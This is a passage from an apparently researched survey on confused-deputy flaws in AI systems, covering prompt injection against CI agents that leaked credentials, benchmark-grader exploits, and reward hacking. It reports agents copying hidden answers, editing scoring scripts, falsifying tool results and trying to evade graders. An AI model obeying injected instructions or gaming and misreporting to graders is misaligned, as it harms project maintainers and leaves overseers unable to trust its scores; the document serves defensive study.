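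According to the maintainers' advisory, reprinted in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, applications were vulnerable even if they loaded only data they had saved themselves. This fits MITRE's definition of a confused deputy. The model's text went into storage as untrusted data and came out looking like the framework's own data. The fix added the missing step when saving. It also turned off automatic access to secrets, narrowed the set of objects the loader creates and blocked Jinja2 templates by default.

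Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its own framework for agents. In the first, a search tool inserted a value from the model into a short piece of Python and evaluated the resulting code. The developers had foreseen the danger and kept a list of forbidden names, but Microsoft's researchers found harmful code that used none of them. Hardy's objection to a list of forbidden files also applies to this list. The fix instead specifies which operations the code may use.

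The second flaw involved a helper function on the host machine that copies files out of the remote sandbox where Semantic Kernel can run a model's code. A developer had accidentally made this function available to the model as a tool. The model could name any location on the host, and the function would save a file there with the host program's permissions. The model is in the position of Hardy's customer, and the helper is in the position of the compiler. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and, for developers who call it themselves, added a check that the location is in a permitted directory.

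Similar faults occur outside these frameworks. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,405 tools on 273 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its system chose security checks based on the description that explains each tool's arguments to the model. For example, if an argument is supposed to name a file in a workspace, the tool should refuse files outside it. The system then tried many unusual inputs and, where it could observe the tool from inside, recorded which files, programs and network connections the tool used. Ordinary testing for crashes would miss many of these faults because the tool finishes normally.

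Ananto and colleagues verified bugs in 343 tools, about one in ten, on 118 of the servers. Their tests show what a tool does with a bad argument, not how often a model would supply one. But they also found that six agent frameworks would carry out a tool call even when the model had only repeated text that someone gave it. A correctly formed call is therefore weak evidence that the model chose to make it.

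### Are these just deserialization bugs?

A security engineer could reasonably object that none of this requires a theory of confused deputies. Programs have mishandled untrusted data for decades, and the advisories for CVE-2025-9141 and the LangChain flaw classify both as deserialization of untrusted data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes another vLLM flaw of this type, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code. The standard advice for all three is to treat outside data as data.

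*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) catalogues ways a model's output can trigger well-known web vulnerabilities, including unsafe database queries, templates and XML parsers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing weaknesses. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares improper handling of model output with deserialization and finds the same basic mistake of treating output as safe to execute. It also identifies a difference, which is that the model generates the harmful text itself. A filter on users' messages may therefore miss it, so the check has to come after the model.

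For the Qwen3-Coder parser, the objection is mostly right. Fixing the bug stops the harm, because a parser can convert numbers and lists without evaluating code, so the flaw is a plain software exploit by the previous section's test. The confused deputy description adds only that the model should count as a requester, which a developer who thinks of the model as part of the server could easily overlook. The slow text pattern is an even clearer case of an ordinary bug.

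Safe deserialization would not have fixed Semantic Kernel's file-copying function, because the function never interpreted the file's contents. The harm came from letting the model choose a location while the function ran with the host's permissions. The designers had to decide which locations the model was allowed to choose.

Hugging Face's converter is harder to classify. A loader that accepted only weights would have kept the file author's code from running, so one could call the choice of loading function the bug. But the existing loader was behaving as documented, so replacing it would have changed what the service accepted. The token would also have remained next to the parser, where the next parsing bug could expose it. Asking whose authority is at stake leads to a second repair, keeping the token away from the process that opens the file. LangChain's maintainers made both kinds of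 change when they corrected the saving code and stopped supplying secrets by default. Either change alone would have prevented the theft of secrets from the environment in the default setup.

Thinking about authority does not find the bugs, however. Cyata found the LangChain flaw by reading code, and Ananto and colleagues found theirs by running tools on difficult inputs. Nor does thinking about authority make a converted file trustworthy. HiddenLayer warned that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model's weights that makes the model misbehave on a certain input. Even a converter with no token and no network connection would copy those weights unchanged into a safetensors file.

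## What authority do automated build runners lend to AI agents?

A CI runner builds and tests code automatically, so it is expected to run strangers' code, which would be a failure in a file converter. The danger depends on what else the machine holds while that code runs. Many projects now also use these machines to run AI agents that sort bug reports, review proposed changes and fix failing tests.

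### What a runner holds

Most of the research concerns GitHub Actions, the automation system of the code-hosting site GitHub. A project's maintainers write a *workflow*, a file that lists jobs and the events that start them. These events include a new pull request or a new *issue*, which is a bug report or request that anyone with an account can usually post on a public project. Each job runs on a runner as a series of steps, and a step can be a command or a reusable component called an action.

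Before each job, GitHub issues a token that gives the job access to the repository. According to GitHub, the token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Maintainers can also give the job secrets, such as cloud credentials, the API key for a paid AI model, or the credentials for publishing a package. The runner usually also has a network connection.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default, so a misbehaving agent on the runner can read secrets and contact any host. The runner's authority is therefore ambient, meaning the agent has it no matter whose text it is reading. GitHub's newer product for running agents keeps credentials outside the agent's container and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, restricts write operations to controlled outputs.

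GitHub limits what outside contributors' code can reach. These contributors normally work on a fork, a separate copy of the project. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an ordinary pull request from a fork starts a job with a read-only token and no secrets. Jobs that start from an issue or a comment do not have these limits. This distinction was reasonable when only people read issues, but the text of an issue can also steer an agent that reads it.

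### Two routes to the runner's authority

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an outsider's text can reach this authority through a model. In the first, the agent runs as a step in the job, and the text misleads it into misusing its own tools. In the second, the model only writes an answer, and a later step in the workflow acts on it.

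OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, had a workflow with both weaknesses. When someone opened an issue, one job gave the issue's title and text to Codex and prompted it to suggest labels. A second job ran a script that had permission to edit issues and applied whatever labels Codex returned. Codex was the confused deputy if the issue text misled it into misusing its tools, and the script was the deputy if the text only changed Codex's answer. OpenAI acknowledged the report of these weaknesses.

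To see how common this is, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces outside text through workflow files, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI actions. It flagged 519, and the researchers reviewed each one and judged 496 exploitable. In 419 of those, a later step acted on the model's output, and in 103 the outside text could steer an agent directly. Both were true of 26 workflows.

Of these 496 workflows, 393 used GitHub's AI Inference action, which Wang and colleagues class as a plain model call rather than an agent. With the action's usual settings, the model can only return text, so the only deputy is the script that acts on that text.

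Wang and colleagues found that 391 of the workflows could change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment, and 307 could run a command or tool. A wrong label is a nuisance, but a command on the runner may reach its secrets. Maintainers who fixed their workflows after a report included those of a testing guide from OWASP, which warns against trusting model output.

Publishing credentials increase the potential harm further. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on the coding agent Cline, in which text in an issue misled an agent and the attacker then tampered with a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse. The tampering compromised a separate release workflow, which made it possible to publish an unauthorised package. The agent acted as a deputy for the issue's author, and the release runner also became a deputy when it used its publishing rights on the attacker's behalf.

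Restricting who can start the agent is the most common protection. The program found 881 workflows with a dangerous path before it accounted for such restrictions, and 362 of these had an effective guard. Most of the guards came with the action rather than from the workflow's author. Yet only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions that Wang and colleagues examined offered a way to control who could start them.

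### Aikido's disclosure

*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 disclosure for Aikido Security, drew attention to the problem in workflows that use Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Aikido sells tools for detecting the problem.

The main example is the Gemini CLI repository, where a Gemini model sorted new issues. The job that ran the model had a token that could edit issues and pull requests, a Gemini key and a Google Cloud token. Aikido made a private copy of the repository with test credentials and posted an issue containing instructions. Gemini followed them and wrote the credentials into the text of the issue, where anyone able to read the issue could have taken them. Google had limited the agent to a few commands, but one of them let it edit issues, so it could still leak the credentials. Gemini was the deputy and made the edit directly,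 with no later script involved.

By default, Claude Code and Codex run only when someone with write access starts them, but maintainers can open them to everyone. Codex is vulnerable only if maintainers also weaken a second setting. When a workflow opened Claude Code to everyone, Aikido could almost always leak a privileged token, even if the workflow left an outsider's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. This casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' advice that workflow authors give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text through restricted commands. The advice presumably helps only if those commands are narrow enough.

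Aikido reports that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and that Google fixed its repository within four days. It does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the count. The flaw itself is better supported, since Google also acknowledged a report about an example Gemini CLI workflow from Wang and colleagues, who found that the latest version fixes the problem. Aikido calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise these pipelines, but another researcher had privately reported a similar attack to Anthropic in October.

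### Three more agents and the missing advisories

That researcher was Aonan Guan, who later worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test agents from Google and GitHub. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes successful attacks on all three companies' agents.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put pull request titles directly into its prompt. Instructions in a title led Claude to collect credentials from the runner and report them as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment. GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection, including a filter on the secrets its commands could see, a scanner for credentials in its changes, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall, for instance, had to let Copilot send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

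The agent was the deputy in each case. The Copilot attack also needed a maintainer to assign an issue to the agent, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. A check on who started Copilot would have passed, because the maintainer was authorized to start it.

Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked one command, though Guan points out that other commands can do the same thing. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues do not count such warnings as a safeguard, because the model reads them alongside the attacker's text. GitHub closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500, calling the problem a known limitation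 of its architecture.

None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports Guan's argument that people who stay on an old version may never learn they are at risk. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, but their replies to Guan suggest they see the attacks as a consequence of the design rather than an ordinary bug. Anthropic's documentation now warns that its action is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests.

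That warning is clear, but only people who go back to the documentation will see it. Flaws of this kind can also receive CVE numbers. Two of the projects that Wang and colleagues contacted fixed similar problems in their own workflows, and each flaw was given one. Microsoft separately found that Anthropic's general Claude Code action could expose a workflow's secrets.

### GitInject's tests on live pipelines

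*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on real GitHub runners because reading a workflow file does not always reveal whether an attack will work. For each run, the researchers' software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow and submits the attacker's pull request or issue. After the job ends, it records the result and deletes the repository. If a successful attack leaves a trace, such as a token in a comment, an ordinary program checks for it. A language model judges the attacks that succeed when a reviewing agent overlooks a flaw, and the researchers checked all its verdicts by hand.

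They compared their results with three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. On a real runner, 14 of the 69 succeeded. AgentDojo predicted 4 of the 14 and wrongly predicted success in 8 of the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure in every case, so they missed all 14 successes but still agreed with the live results 80 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for AgentDojo.

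The simulated machines lacked a real runner's stored token, so an agent that obeyed the attacker found nothing to steal. They also did not enforce the real limits. In one test outside this comparison, Claude moved a project's release label to unreviewed code in all five runs when the attack came from the owner's account. When it came from an outsider's account, the job never started because the workflow required information that GitHub does not supply for forks. Isbarov and colleagues note that the benchmarks were not designed for build runners and that a simulator could include these details.

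The main tests covered eleven attacks on agents from four providers, though not every attack applied to every agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked on at least one model. By that measure, 3 of 7 attacks succeeded against Claude, 5 of 5 against Codex, 5 of 8 against Gemini and 2 of 3 against Cline. These totals are a poor way to rank the products. For example, two of the five successes against Codex occurred only with GPT-4o mini, the oldest OpenAI model tested.

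Where the agent found the instruction mattered more. Coding agents look in the repository for a file of standing instructions from the project's maintainers. A pull request can add or change that file, and in these workflows the runner loaded the pull request's version before the agent began its review. The table gives the number of attacks that worked through each route, excluding those that only ran up costs.

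| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

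For each model, one of the two instruction-file attacks stole a credential and the other corrupted a review. In the review attack, the pull request added code with a subtle security flaw, and according to the planted file, another team was responsible for checking such code. Claude left the flaw out of its review but reported it when the file was absent.

The agent was the deputy in both cases, but much of the fault lay in the surrounding software, which presented an outsider's text as the maintainers' own. Even an agent that obeyed only its maintainers would have followed that text. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted anyway, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, did not. A model can therefore sometimes reject such a file based on its contents.

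Each attack ran five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. With so few runs, an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. The researchers also changed the Gemini workflow to use a trigger that gives secrets to pull requests from forks, an option that Google documents with a security warning. GitHub normally gives a fork's job only a read-only token, which would be less useful to an attacker.

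The instruction-file attacks also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, where the researchers ran Claude Code in workflows they had written. On Hugging Face, Claude revealed a token even when the instruction was in the pull request's description, an approach that had failed on the other two sites. The researchers suspect that the agent there did not separate the two sources of text, but they did not test this.

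Isbarov and colleagues then tried several protections against the nine attacks that used pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much each protection interfered with normal work.

| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not save the repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
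| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four of the above | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 9 | 4 |

GitHub's standard step for downloading a project's code saves the repository token on the runner's disk unless the workflow turns this off. Turning it off takes one line and stopped three attacks without affecting any ordinary task. This did not protect the Gemini key, which was stored elsewhere on the runner. Restricting the agent's tools protected that key but had no effect on the attacks that corrupted a review, because those attacks needed no tools.

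Removing Markdown files blocked every attack that used an instruction file, but it also removes legitimate documentation. Some agents now accept instructions in other formats, so a list of files to remove would soon go out of date. One attack got past every defense except the filter on authors. An outsider submitted a very long pull request to make the model do expensive work, and so borrowed the authority to spend the maintainers' money, about $1.11 each time.

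The author filter stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. But it also prevents the agent from reviewing outsiders' work, which is the main reason many open-source projects use an automated reviewer. Requiring a maintainer's approval before each run has a similar drawback, and once a run is approved, the agent is as exposed as before.

### Outside attackers and models acting alone

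Most of this evidence involves someone outside the project trying to mislead an agent. None of these studies reports a model misusing a runner on its own initiative.

Real attacks of this kind also seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text the site hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, 24 of which addressed a particular agent the project ran. In nine, the attacker had evidently studied the project's workflow, because the text named the agent's real tools or output fields. The search did not cover visible instructions, like the pull request title in Guan's attack on Claude.

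Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks to five newer models with imitation tools. Four models obeyed none of them, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, obeyed eight. Luna is small and fast, so it is a natural choice for reading every new issue. It obeyed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict, the type it was most vulnerable to. One of these, in an issue in a Microsoft repository, instructed the model screening issues to report that the issue had passed. If such an attack works, the model acts as a deputy for the issue's author, and the workflow that relies on its verdict is a second deputy.

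In another case, a small game's software posts players' feature requests as issues for a coding agent to implement. One player requested a new command that would also secretly award them a million points. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent complied. If it did, the game would have run the agent's code with the game's authority over the scores.

These results apply only partly to a model that acts without an attacker. A script that acts on a model's answer without checking it is vulnerable with or without an attacker. The labelling script in OpenAI's repository would have applied a wrong label whether an outsider had suggested it or Codex had made a mistake, and a check on the answer would catch both.

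An agent that runs as a step in the job already has access to the runner's token and secrets by default. If it used them for its own ends, the failure would be excess permission or exposed credentials rather than a confused deputy. Limiting who can start the agent was the only single protection that stopped every attack in GitInject's comparison, but it would not help here, because a trusted maintainer could start an agent that then misbehaved. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would still work.

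## How can a test-taker's output steer the grader?

Much like a build runner, a grader that runs submitted code executes an outsider's program on a machine that holds things the outsider lacks. A build machine usually holds credentials, while a grading machine holds the hidden tests, the reference answers and the right to record a score. Other graders are language models, which read an answer instead of running it. They usually have less access, but their scores can depend on details unrelated to the answer's quality.

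### What each kind of grader has to trust

A code grader typically puts the submission into a test environment, runs hidden tests on it, collects the results and writes a score. The model under test is only allowed to supply the submission, while the grader can read the tests and write the score. The grader has to rely on the results having come from the tests, even though the submission's code was running at the same time.

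The less the grader shares with the submission, the safer the grading is. If they share files, the submission may be able to read the answers or change the tests. If they share a process, meaning one running program with its own memory, the submission may be able to change the results before the grader records them. If they share a network, the submission may be able to reach a server that stores the answers, or get another service to fetch them. Any of these can give the model part of the grader's authority without anyone deciding to grant it.

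A model judge usually receives a question and an answer, often with a reference answer for comparison, and returns a verdict that other software records. Prompt injection can make the judge follow instructions in the answer instead of assessing it. A bad answer that contains no instructions can also pass if the judge makes the comparison incorrectly.

### The hidden reference library

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its models' intrusion into Hugging Face describes a case from training in which an agent got the answer through a testing service. The agent's task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and check whether the outputs matched those of its own version. The agent found a vulnerability in this set-up that let it write files into the environment that held the library. It then had direct access to the library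 and copied it exactly into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

The comparison service needed access to the library. The agent was entitled to use that access only to learn how the library responded to particular inputs. But the service had no barrier between the part that handled the agent's requests and the part that held the library. OpenAI calls the fault a vulnerability, which suggests a plain software exploit rather than borrowed authority in the strict sense. Even so, the design left something valuable where a bug could expose it, as with the token in Hugging Face's converter.

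The grader that scored the final submission failed differently. It gave the agent no access to anything, but it rewarded copying as if it were reconstruction, because an exact copy of a library passes any test of whether it behaves like the original. The agent seems to have noticed the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent asking in its reasoning whether there was a "grading integrity issue" and concluding, "We just need solve. Fine."

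Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training was simpler. The agent usually found answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which didn't require a service to act on its behalf.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined how easily an agent could get a high score on popular benchmarks without doing the work. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's scoring, list its flaws and write a program that exploits them. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test.

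BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. On nine of them, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where it could exploit fewer than 90 per cent of the tasks. The table shows the main flaws that made these exploits possible, including two for some benchmarks.

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
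| The grader trusts results that the submission can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The grader executes or unsafely parses the agent's data | NetArena, AgentBench |
| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The scoring rule accepts answers it should reject | MLE-Bench, WebArena |

SWE-bench Verified, for example, restores its own test files before it scores a submission. But it runs the tests in the same container as the submitted code and accepts the results from that container. Submitters are entitled to change how the project behaves but not to decide which tests passed, and the benchmark has no way to allow the first without also allowing the second.

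Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. This resembles the earlier test for borrowed authority, which was whether fixing bugs alone would stop the harm. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it tried again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

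On the four benchmarks that had improved, up to three rounds of repair brought the share below 10 per cent, and on WebArena and OSWorld BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better separation in the original designs. SWE-bench Pro doesn't fit that explanation neatly, because it was one of the four despite having both of the first two flaws in the table.

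The audit measured what the graders would accept from a system that was looking for weaknesses. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that had not been told to cheat. Each agent had to improve a machine-learning model's test score, and the scoring script was in the agent's own workspace. The agents changed the scoring in half of the runs. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the script outside the workspace, the changes had no effect, though the median run took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

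That rate is hard to generalise because Atinafu and Cohen used only two language models, one of them very small, and two agent designs. The rate was one half for both models, but that would also happen if one design always changed the scoring and the other never did. The experiment is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of protection. In scripted attacks, a clean copy of the scoring script did not stop the agent from training on the held-out test data, and blocking access to the data did not protect the script, so only the two protections together stopped both attacks.

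An agent that edits a scoring script in its own workspace is using excess permission, since it can write there directly. The grading software becomes a confused deputy when it runs the altered script and records the result as its own measurement.

### How often models under test do this

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had reward hacked in 30.4 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one task the rate was almost 100 per cent, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. That task was to speed up a model-training program while leaving the resulting weights nearly unchanged. The grader compared the new weights with a baseline, and an agent could skip the training by copying the baseline. As in the library case, the agent could get hold of the answer, but here it didn't need a service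 to do so. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that METR also saw models change tests or scoring code.

The problem persists in newer models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some unrelated to programming, and found that every model exploited flaws in how the task was specified. Agents also don't have to set out to attack the grader. In the tests described in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the system prompt does not mention evaluation, but an agent can come across a parser or scoring script while exploring its workspace for the task.

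A system can exploit its grader without reasoning about it, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep a program that gets past the check. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make code for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. The system generated many programs and kept improving the ones that scored well. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a correction in which the company said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the check for correct results. Sakana then made its evaluation software more robust.

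The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a secret string, called a flag, in a simulated network. It counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

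AISI's models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their targets, and probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer. Only the last depends on the evaluation software acting for the model, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how often graders become confused deputies. AISI used a language model to find the cheating attempts and considers its figures lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

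The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found much lower rates when it counted only successes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the centre's old test logs for two kinds of cheating: "solution contamination", where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, solution contamination led to success in at least 0.1 per cent of logs and grader gaming in 0.2 per cent. On the centre's version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, the figure for grader gaming was at least 4.8 per cent, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

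### Attempts to mislead graders

The tests that led to the July 2026 intrusion used ExploitGym, in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a particular vulnerability. Some agents obtained flags in other ways and showed concern that an automated grader would notice. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs. It reports that none of the attempts it saw to alter their tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately received. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

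METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) complicates this finding. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, analysed about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 per cent, an agent had falsified some of the tool results shown in the transcript. All the examples they noticed were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

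The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent altered the logs after the system recorded them. METR saw no successful attempt to do that either. But an unaltered log can still contain a false result if the agent has tampered with the software that supplies it, and this would mislead a grader just as an altered log would. OpenAI's finding is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

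The agents were also trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They had read the published description of ExploitGym, in which the grader checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version passed any correct flag, no matter how the agent got it, so this effort did nothing for their scores. According to METR, the agents could have passed with flags they had already worked out.

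### Judges that accept empty answers

A model judge can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with anything. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that take a question, a reference answer and a response, and classify the response as matching the reference or not. They became suspicious when a model in training started producing very short responses that contained no solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

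To test this, they gave judges ten responses that contained no answer. Some were just a punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were stock phrases used to introduce a solution. The questions came from five collections, including school arithmetic and advanced mathematics. The correct verdict was always no, so every yes was a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates for one collection, which covers many subjects.

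| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Rate for the most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Judges built for the task were not always safer than general models. General-Verifier did fairly well, but it accepted a blank space 66.8 per cent of the time on one collection of mathematics problems. GPT-o1 accepted one stock phrase 10.8 per cent of the time on another collection. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

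Zhao and colleagues made the last two judges in the table by retraining existing models on 160,000 graded examples and 20,000 added responses that contained only a solution's first sentence, which they labelled as wrong. None of the added responses matched the ten test responses. The retrained judges rejected nearly all the empty responses, although the larger one still accepted up to 5.1 per cent on one collection. Retraining did not make the judges stricter across the board, and the smaller one's verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

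Asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and removing the question from the prompt helped substantially. This may be because a judge that sees the question can solve it and then approve its own solution instead of the response. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes this tendency and reports that it is stronger in larger models. The survey also covers attacks that place instructions in the answer, which judges remain vulnerable to.

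Evaluators also use model judges to look for cheating, with mixed results. *EvilGenie* (2025) found a judge highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that judges are unreliable at detecting when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task. Detecting a false report requires information about what happened in the agent's environment, which may not be clear from the text given to the judge.

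### Is a wrong grader a confused deputy?

The comparison service gave an agent access it should not have had, whereas a judge that accepts a blank answer has only made a mistake. The judge would still meet the formal condition for a confused deputy if a model were entitled only to the score its work deserves.

But on this reading, every grading mistake in a model's favour would be a confused deputy problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* notes that test suites can also reject correct solutions, and nobody would call that lending authority. A badly written test can cause both kinds of error, so the fault seems to lie in the measurement rather than the permissions.

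It seems clearer to call a case a confused deputy problem only if software with no knowledge of the subject could have refused the request by checking who was asking for what. In the library case, such software could have kept the agent's files out of the environment that held the library. It could also stop submitted code from reporting its own test results. It could not reject a blank answer or a crashed server, because a model is allowed to submit an answer and have it graded, so those cases need better grading instead.

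Instructions hidden in an answer create a confused deputy problem, even though the judge has no special access for the model to exploit. The model may supply an answer, but only the evaluation's operator may tell the judge how to grade. A judge that follows the hidden instructions treats the model's words as the operator's, and no simple check can reliably prevent this.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction and relate the boundary failures to classic confused deputies. They set out six conditions that software can check, such as whether hidden information stayed hidden and whether the score came from a trusted source. They leave reviewers to judge a seventh condition, whether a passing result means what the benchmark's designers intended.

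In two of the cases, the grader ran in isolation from the agent and still gave full marks. In the first, an agent had to prove a theorem, and its submission included a setting that switched off part of the proof checker. This was a failure of authority, because the agent was allowed to submit a proof but not to configure the checker, and the permitted file let it do both despite the isolation. In the second, an agent had to work out which records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository and converted them to the required format. It used none of the grader's authority, and its submission looked just like an honest one. Another agent earned the same score on that task by analysing the records.

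Zheng and colleagues examined 456 runs in detail and found reward hacking in 314. They drew these from more than 31,000 runs and included some in which the hacking had been deliberately elicited, so the figures don't show how common it is. On ClawsBench, almost all of the failures involved agents seeing protected information. On Terminal-Bench 3, the most common failures were shortcuts that could be identified only by a judgment about the task, and agents gaining control over parts of the grading. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure under the first four conditions, but none of the six isolation methods they studied helped when the grader accepted the wrong thing.

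## What happens when a steered score becomes a training reward?

A wrong evaluation score misleads the people who read it, and when the score is also a training reward, the reward pipeline uses it to adjust the model's weights. A converter or build runner that acts for the wrong party might leak a file or publish a package, whereas a reward pipeline changes the model that made the request, which can affect what the model does on later tasks.

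The model may submit attempts but doesn't have permission to edit its own weights. The pipeline has that permission and uses it after every batch. If submitted code has altered its own test results, the grader acts as a deputy when it records them, and the pipeline acts as a second deputy when it trains on them. If a judge has mistaken a blank answer for a correct one, the problem is only a measurement error. The pipeline makes the same update in both cases because it receives only a number.

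### From an attempt to an update

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model in this way. At each of 10,400 steps, the model answered 32 questions, 16 times each. Simple programs graded the answers, for example by comparing a final answer with a reference or running code against tests. The pipeline then compared the 16 rewards for each question and adjusted the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. Apart from some rules about format, the reward depended only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it.

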